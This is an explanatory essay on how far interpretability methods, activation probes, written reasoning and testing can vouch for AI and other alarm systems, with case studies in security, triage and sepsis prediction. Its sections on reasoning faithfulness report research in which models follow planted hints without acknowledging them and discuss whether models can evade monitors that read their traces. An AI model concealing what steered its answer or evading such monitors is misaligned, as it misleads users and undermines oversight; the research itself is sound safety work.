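Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even there they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their findings existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in a particular context and may or may not operate elsewhere.

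Each graph shows part of what the method leaves unexplained. The replacement model never reproduces the original exactly, so the software makes up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. When the researchers traced how the model finds the opposite of "small", a crucial step seemed to work by changing those patterns, so the graph couldn't show it. Some of their interventions also had interesting effects only when they were far stronger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

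The work is also slow. The researchers say the overall picture usually becomes clear after one or two hours, not counting experiments to confirm it. If analyzing a gun detector's decisions took as long, reviewing the roughly 300 objects a day that Omnilert's software may flag in Baltimore County would require at least 300 hours of expert time daily. At that pace, the method is better suited to investigating one serious error than to routinely checking alarms.

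### Several circuits for one behaviour

An inquiry might find a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections that reproduces the behaviour in question when run alone. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria justify calling such a circuit *the* mechanism, using networks small enough to examine every candidate.

Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. A person could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tried removing every possible combination of units and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read the units of each circuit as logic gates, accepting any reading that matched the activations. They found an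 average of 535.8 valid readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

Starting with candidate algorithms didn't help either. Researchers took two and searched the network for groups of units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when those steps were edited. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

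These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which units carry out the same algorithm, which matters little to someone deciding whether to trust an alarm. Different algorithms matter more, because they can give different answers on untested inputs. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only toy networks and that large models may not have the same problem, though they think someone would need to show why. They consider choosing the simplest circuit, but in their experiments this did not narrow the explanations to one.

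One can accept several explanations of a network if each predicts what the network does or helps people change it. That standard is enough for an engineer who wants to suppress a bad feature, but not for a regulator who has been shown one harmless circuit and told that it is how the network works.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Experiments in 2026 give much more systematic causal evidence. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer and each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the activations that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. When applied to new activations, the lens returns a ranked list of words.

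When the prompt was about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new intermediate in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. A 70 per cent success rate in a causal test is far stronger evidence than a few selected examples, but the edit still failed to redirect the answer in the other 30 per cent of cases.

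A related experiment measured how much of what a probe detects affects the network's answer. For 90 questions, the researchers built a probe for the intermediate concept and split its direction into two parts. One part consisted of up to 25 lens directions and typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Swapping only this part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the lens directions at their original values. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little influence on the answer except through the lens directions.

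Whether the model uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was evident but not named. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A probe for language would presumably have worked in all four tasks without revealing this difference.

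The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length in some way. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens directions that represent numbers did not move the line breaks. When the model had to state the length, the numbers did appear, and the swap changed its answer.

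The lens can reveal only part of the computation behind an alarm. Its directions account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Suppressing the ten strongest directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on multi-step questions close to zero but hardly affected simple classification, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Deciding whether to raise an alarm is also classification, so the lens may miss much of the relevant computation. The model's weights are not public, which makes independent checks harder, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model.

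### From a mechanism to an error rate

An investigator with access to Omnilert's network could use these methods to help settle why the crisp-bag alert went off. They could find the features active in that frame, suppress the one for a gripping hand and see whether the score fell below the threshold. If it did, the hand contributed to this alarm, as Maryland's inspector general believed. The glare on the bag may also have contributed, since both may have been necessary.

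The same result would not show that the network ignores everything else. An intervention tests a mechanism only on the inputs the researcher chose, and the network can use a different mechanism on other inputs. Lindsey and colleagues write that, when looking for hidden dangers in language models, there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the important computation. A search that finds nothing should therefore reduce suspicion only slightly. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a detector has a hidden fault, and a search would find such a fault one time in four. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.075/0.975, or 7.7 per cent.

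Measuring the error rate still requires running the whole system on a representative set of cases with known outcomes, even if its internal features have been identified. For example, ablations on 200 photographs of guns might show that every alarm depended on a feature labelled "gun", which would suggest that the network was raising alarms for the right reason. But the feature is itself a detector, which may respond to some crisp bags and miss some pistols. The 200 photographs cannot be used to measure how often this happens, because they were chosen for setting off correct alarms and so contain no errors.

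### Probes as alarms

Some developers use a probe itself as an alarm. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built one to flag conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, where a language model's output could have serious consequences. The probe reads the activations of layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The model already computes these activations to answer the user, so the probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model doing the same job.

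The researchers trained the probe on synthetic examples written by another language model, GPT-4o, and tested it on six datasets from other sources. The average AUROC was above 0.91. But with the threshold set so that 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones. The best language model used as a monitor caught 55 per cent.

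Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, which is probably a far larger share than in an ordinary chat service. The table applies the probe's sensitivity of 43 per cent and specificity of 99 per cent to 10,000 conversations at different base rates.

| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,150 | 50 | 2,850 | 98% |
| 1% | 43 | 99 | 57 | 30% |
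| 0.1% | 4 | 100 | 6 | 4% |

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They recommend using probes as a first filter that needs little compute, with a slower monitor checking what the probes flag.

Even these figures may be optimistic. GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and the researchers discarded those it rated as ambiguous or was unsure about. A working alarm would have to classify those conversations too. The researchers checked samples of the labels by hand and found good agreement, but they accept that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes rather than a broader one.

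The probe also relies on shortcuts. It raised a false alarm when someone asked whether it was wrong to use an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and the alarm disappeared when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes conversation. A probe can therefore still have the problems of other detectors, even though it reads a network's activations instead of its text.

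The design of the two-stage system also depends on the test data. Because the probe's scores were poorly calibrated, the researchers used the median score, rather than 0.5, as the point of greatest uncertainty, and sent the conversations closest to it to a language model for a second check. When half of all conversations are high-stakes, the median lies near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1 per cent are, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one, and the language model would mostly check conversations that hardly need it. An operator would have to select conversations with scores near the alarm threshold instead.

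Labelled conversations from the intended setting can improve the probe considerably. Adding 32 raised its performance, and adding more made it outperform the best language model that the researchers had only prompted to act as a monitor. Half of the added conversations were high-stakes. If 1 per cent of conversations in the intended setting were high-stakes, an operator would have to read about 1,600 to find the 16 needed for a set of 32, and would then need others to measure how often the improved probe is wrong.

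## Reasons that language models state in words

Some alarms now come with written reasons. A hospital or security team can give a language model a patient's history or an intrusion alert, and the model returns a verdict with a few sentences justifying it. These reasons are the most accessible explanation of an alarm because people can read them without knowing about activations or Shapley values. Whether they are also faithful depends on how the model produces them.

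### How a model writes its reasons

A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. The network takes all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In chain-of-thought prompting, which *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits to Wei and colleagues, the user asks for intermediate steps before the answer. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long trace of these steps before a shorter response to the user.

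The verdict is one more word in this sequence. The network computes it from both the reasons already written and the original input, so something in the input can affect the verdict without appearing in the reasons. Suppose a model computes its score for escalating an intrusion alert from a number z. A suspicious login, which the model has written about, adds 1 to z, and a note in the file that a colleague thinks the alert is harmless subtracts 2. Then z is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the model closes the alert. Without the note, z would be 1 and the score 0.73, but the paragraph about the login could be identical.

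The note can also influence the paragraph by making reassuring sentences slightly more likely at each step. In that case, the written reasons contribute to the verdict but still omit the note's influence on them.

### Planting a cue

Researchers test for such omissions by adding a biasing cue to the prompt and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. Turpin and colleagues used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the cue.

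Young's own version has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. For those cases, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the traces for 12 of those answers acknowledge it, the acknowledgement rate is 40 per cent. The calculation leaves out the other 70 answers because a trace can be accurate without mentioning a hint that had no effect.

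Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young used the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found 10,276 answers that the hints had influenced. The table gives both sets of results, but includes only five of Young's 12 models.

| Model | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – |
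| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 75% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 90% |

The rate for DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled between the two tests, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The definition has a large effect on the rate. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 99 per cent when Young first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and then used language models to judge only the unclear cases, but 68 per cent when another model judged whether the reasoning in each trace depended on the hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) applies a similarly strict rule to clinical questions and does not count a cue mentioned only at the end, as a check on an answer already reached. Rates from different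 studies are therefore hard to compare, but comparisons within one study are safer.

Young found that reasoning traces acknowledged 79 per cent of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54 per cent of those presented as a professor's opinion, and 36 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Opinions and earlier verdicts are common in patient records and security logs, so the cues that a model that reviews alarms is most likely to meet may also be the ones its text tends to omit. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness differs between cues in a user's message and the same cues in the output of a software tool, which is where such a model gets much of its information.

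### What the trace contains and the response omits

Many users never see the trace because the developers of leading commercial models withhold it in full. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint in about 88 per cent of traces but only 29 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Commercial models have the same problem with medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three of them 100 exam questions, each with a hint naming a wrong option. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74 per cent of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 per cent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half the cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

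A misleading cue that changes a language model's answers more often can also be one that its responses mention less often. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each question, either an invented clinical claim in favour of a wrong option or a bare statement that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21 per cent of the time after the invented claim and 49 per cent after the bare statement. In a subset of 1,153 questions, its responses left out the claim in 52 per cent of cases and the statement in 87 per cent.

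The researchers then examined how a cue works when the trace never mentions it, using 40 such traces from a small open model that all ended in the planted answer. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining pull towards the planted answer had to come from the written text. In traces with invented claims, the planted answer typically reached a probability of 50 per cent about a third of the way through. In traces with bare statements, this happened almost three-quarters of the way through, but the researchers had no traces produced without a cue and so could not tell how late a model normally settles on an answer. The text helped produce these wrong answers, but a doctor reading it would not see that a cue had prompted the argument.

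### Correct reasons for a wrong verdict

A model can also state the right facts and still reach the wrong conclusion. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public on how urgently they need care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, in 16 variations each, and compared its advice with the judgement of three physicians. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

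Asthma cases accounted for 28 of these 33 misses. In one explanation, the system described raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but gave this sign too little weight and wrote that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

Given identical test results in a diabetic emergency, some responses recommended emergency care because the condition could worsen quickly, while others recommended waiting because the patient was not severely unstable. One of eight responses about a white patient advised waiting, compared with four of eight about a Black patient. That difference could be chance, and the researchers found no significant effect of race overall. Readers cannot tell from the explanations whether race affected the advice, since each gives a medical reason.

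In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) identified a likely cause of missed emergencies, one that such explanations leave out. They asked GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, how likely each patient was to need emergency care, and asked separately for a recommendation. The models they tested ranked patients very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50 per cent more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

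Much of the problem may therefore have been an unstated assumption about how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. How much proof a doctor should require depends on the harm a miss would do, so saying that the findings "don't prove" respiratory failure is not a purely medical judgement. Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the exact product, and the threshold did not explain all of the product's misses.

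Newer models also sometimes identify the danger but give poor advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 50 responses per model to high-risk respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 identified every warning sign in 44 responses and gave acceptable advice in 42. For Grok 4.1, the numbers were 34 and 31. At least two of ChatGPT's responses and three of Grok's therefore identified every warning sign but gave unacceptable advice.

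*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in conversations between nurses and patients. Six models based their urgency ratings almost entirely on the first four turns, in which the patient describes the main complaint. Deleting turns from the next part of the conversation hardly changed the ratings. Yet when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list danger signs that came up after the opening, both found relevant ones. Turning on written reasoning improved the ratings of only one of the six models, and only slightly.

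The required answer format can also change a model's verdict. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) asked for either a letter or free text about the same 60 cases. Free text made a small version of Google's Gemma 3 about 17 percentage points more accurate and a larger version 10 points less accurate.

### Language models as reviewers of security alerts

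A model that reviews intrusion alerts also has to gather the evidence itself. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, using 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity, 225 of them part of an attack. For each alert, a model searched the surrounding logs and then either closed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the model's reasoning, and each missed 40 to 70 per cent of the attack alerts.

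The records of these investigations show where the reasoning failed. When searches made to investigate an attack alert returned nothing, four of the five methods closed the alert at least 88 per cent of the time. But an empty result shows only that the search found nothing, perhaps because it covered the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

Extra reasoning did not help when the model used it to review its own verdicts. When the model criticised and revised its verdicts, it corrected 16 errors but made 79 correct verdicts wrong. A second method, in which it wrote and answered checking questions, corrected 25 errors but made 132 correct verdicts wrong. In these reviews, the model often reinterpreted the evidence already in the text instead of looking for more.

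Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it in a separate context, and a third judges between them and requires stronger evidence for closing an alert. It missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. But they designed it after studying failures on the same alerts. The sample is also easier than it looks, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2 per cent of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. That shortcut would fail on a network where ordinary visitors trigger the same errors. With so few attack alerts from other rules, the 3.1 per cent is also weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

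### When the text has to carry the computation

Hint experiments test a kind of influence that needs no written steps. A model can copy a professor's answer in a single run, whether or not its text mentions the professor. But in one run, information passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps the model can compute. To solve a problem that needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result, which becomes input to the next run. If a necessary result is missing from the text, the answer will probably be wrong.

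Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have difficulty evading monitors when a task requires them to reason in writing. Linzmayer and Elhadad summarise the research as showing that monitors that read this reasoning do well when a task forces a model to write out the reasoning behind its misbehaviour, and worse when the influence is implicit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible for a long calculation, where the model can really use the steps it writes even if the text omits what prompted them.

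Even traces from hint experiments contain useful information. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second model, the monitor, read each trace and estimate whether something other than clinical evidence had steered the answer. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the monitor caught 46 per cent of the steered answers from GPT-OSS-120B. This rose to 78 per cent when they described the typical signs to it, though they had derived these signs from the same data. When the monitor read only the responses, it never caught more than 32 per cent for any model. If one answer in 100 were steered, only about 14 per cent of the monitor's alarms would be correct, even at its best detection rate. Developers still rely on such monitoring. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that OpenAI's August 2026 containment plan for its next frontier model depended on monitors that read traces.

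Models also need written steps for fewer tasks as they improve. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler text, which allows more computation but records none of it. The filler text raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46 to 57 per cent on one task and from 72 to 82 per cent on another.

A model's written reasoning is therefore most informative when the model cannot reach its verdict without writing down a long series of steps, and when the reader can see all of them. A model may need to write out its steps to reconstruct an intruder's movements from hundreds of log entries, but it does not need to do so to close an alert because a colleague called it harmless.

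### Checking a stated reason

A reviewer can check the claims in a stated reason against the record. If the stated reason for closing an alert is that the login came from an employee's usual address, the reviewer can look up the address. If the claim is true, the reviewer can then decide whether it justifies closing the alert, whatever led the model to close it. A claim that there was no related activity is harder to check, because the reviewer has to see which searches the model ran and perhaps widen them.

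Researchers can also test a stated reason by removing the fact it cites and running the model again. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this for software that matches patients to clinical trials, and found that asking a language model what would change its decision was not a reliable way to find out.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the phrases that models had quoted as reasons, one at a time, and only about 10 per cent of these deletions changed the answer. They take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but some of the phrases may have been redundant. One of their questions describes a baby with light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, all signs of the same rare syndrome, so a model could reach the same answer with any one of them removed.

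Checking a model's claims tests the evidence for one verdict, but it doesn't show how reliable the model is. A reviewer of the asthma case could have confirmed that the patient's carbon dioxide was raised, but the advice to wait would still have been dangerous. Similarly, confirming every claim the model made about 100 escalated alerts would not show how many attacks it had missed, because the missed attacks are among the alerts it closed.

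## What testing shows, and what it cannot show about rare events

A test measures an alarm system's error rate only on the cases in the test. How well that rate predicts errors among next year's patients, or in another city's schools, depends on how closely they resemble those cases. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it is used on. Such a shift can make an alarm unreliable even if the software stays the same.

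### A simple model that failed

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score. It was proprietary, but anyone who had the weights could have worked out a score by hand.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent). That threshold was within the range Epic suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction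 model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

These figures imply 843 correct alarms and 6,128 false ones. By the calculation used earlier for the Tufts hospitals, the model was worth having only if a miss was between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Most of the correct alarms were for patients who got antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 were for patients who did not, or one in every 38 hospitalisations with an alarm.

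Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the gap to how Epic labeled cases. Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that antibiotics were among the model's inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so an order is an excellent predictor of sepsis under that definition, but an alarm that follows the order comes too late to help. The Michigan researchers therefore excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

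Singh does not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The company and the university defined sepsis and its onset differently, and each AUROC may be correct for its own definition. A hospital that compares only the two AUROCs would not notice that the definitions differ.

Performance also varied between hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside tests of the first version in which AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research that found the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

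The model's simple form did not prevent these problems. A doctor could have recalculated every score by hand without learning that the alarm missed two in three sepsis cases. A list of the inputs might have made someone suspicious of the antibiotics, but only counting could show how bad the problem was. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, even though a count had been published by then.

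### The second version at four health systems

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, the one in the Tufts study, uses decision trees instead of a weighted sum and is harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the health systems, they found the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
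|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

These differences remained even though each system had already adjusted the model to its own past patients. They are large enough to make using another system's threshold dangerous. If Michigan had adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, or even the Tufts study's 25, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of its alarms were false than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

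Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis when patients arrive with it than when it develops in hospital. At Emory, 72 per cent of the cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 per cent at Michigan. The Michigan and Oregon data also came only from large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated conditions.

The 60 per cent sensitivity figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as cases without an alarm lowers the sensitivity there from 60 to 42 per cent. At Emory, where the exclusion removed about 10 per cent of cases, the sensitivity falls to 54 per cent.

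Every site's count of misses also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. And because the alarms were live, one could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who was not septic. That patient could then meet the study's definition, making a false alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this did not happen often.

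At the same four sites, the first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site and every threshold. The comparison somewhat favours the second version because, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on the same definition of sepsis that the four-system study used for its test, whereas the first version was trained on billing records. But the second version's AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The evidence that the second version performed better, despite being less readable, comes entirely from counting results.

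### What a run without errors proves

Michigan's 1,345 sepsis cases were enough to place the sensitivity between 57 and 62 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Developers of alarms for rarer events often have no errors to count, and a short record without errors is weak evidence of reliability.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a harmless case with probability p. If the cases are independent, the chance that it flags none of n harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

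(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,000 independent trials may still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 such series of trials would be free of false alarms. This is what 95 per cent confidence means here, and it is a weaker claim than a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.3 per cent.

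To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per century, its operators need to run it for about 300 years without one. If one false alarm occurs during the test, they need about 474 years in total. A company with 300 identical installations could collect 300 years of experience in one year, but only if the sites' errors are independent and their conditions are typical of later use. For example, a fault that appears only in unusual weather might go undetected at every site during a mild year and then affect them all the next year.

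Misses are harder to bound because real events are scarcer than harmless cases.

| Real events, none of them missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A school district might stage 20 tests with actors who draw replica pistols. If the detector finds all 20, it could still miss about one gun in seven. That estimate assumes that future attackers will resemble the actors and that the tests are independent. If all 20 take place in one well-lit corridor, they are closer to repeats of a single test.

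### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before deep learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that flight software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

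Their argument begins with the point that software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the start. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. A trained network that has been frozen likewise gives the same response to the same image, and its error rate depends on how often it receives images that it gets wrong.

Engineers can try to predict a program's reliability by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to a program whose failure probability fell from 98 per cent per input after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. On that trend, it would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Common faults appear earlier than rare ones, so each repair improves the program less than the previous one. *Validation of Ultra-High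 Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini therefore see no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time again. The problem is probably worse for a deep network, because engineers usually correct it by retraining, which can change its response to every input.

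Littlewood and Strigini also put the value of a clean record in a form that is easier to use than a confidence bound. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 40 years without a failure, the chance of ten more is 40/50, or 80 per cent, and the chance of another 40 is 50 per cent. An observer with no other reason for confidence must therefore watch a system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

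If a development method has produced five successful systems out of five, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the sixth to succeed with a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent, which is far from enough for high-stakes decisions. Engineers trust a bridge partly because they built it to carry more than its expected load, and a bridge that holds a heavy lorry will hold a light one. Software lacks this continuity because it fails on particular combinations of inputs that nobody would have identified as stressful. Image networks have the same problem and fail on some pictures that people find easy.

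In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but the main doubt then is whether the simulation is realistic and the program that checks the results is correct. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands. By the rule above, demonstrating this would take three billion demands without a failure.

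Some specialists think that engineers should not assign probabilities to design faults, because people can easily deceive themselves with the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a probability can also show how little a test has established. They deny setting a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect.

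### False alarms of missile attack

Missile warning combines very rare events with very high stakes. The publicly known false alarms came from radars, satellites and conventional computers, and none involved a deep network.

The first false alarm listed in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) occurred in 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

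Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. At three in the morning, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone that 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. A minute before he meant to telephone the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

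The attack shown on the screens was a simulation that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow fed into the live display. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

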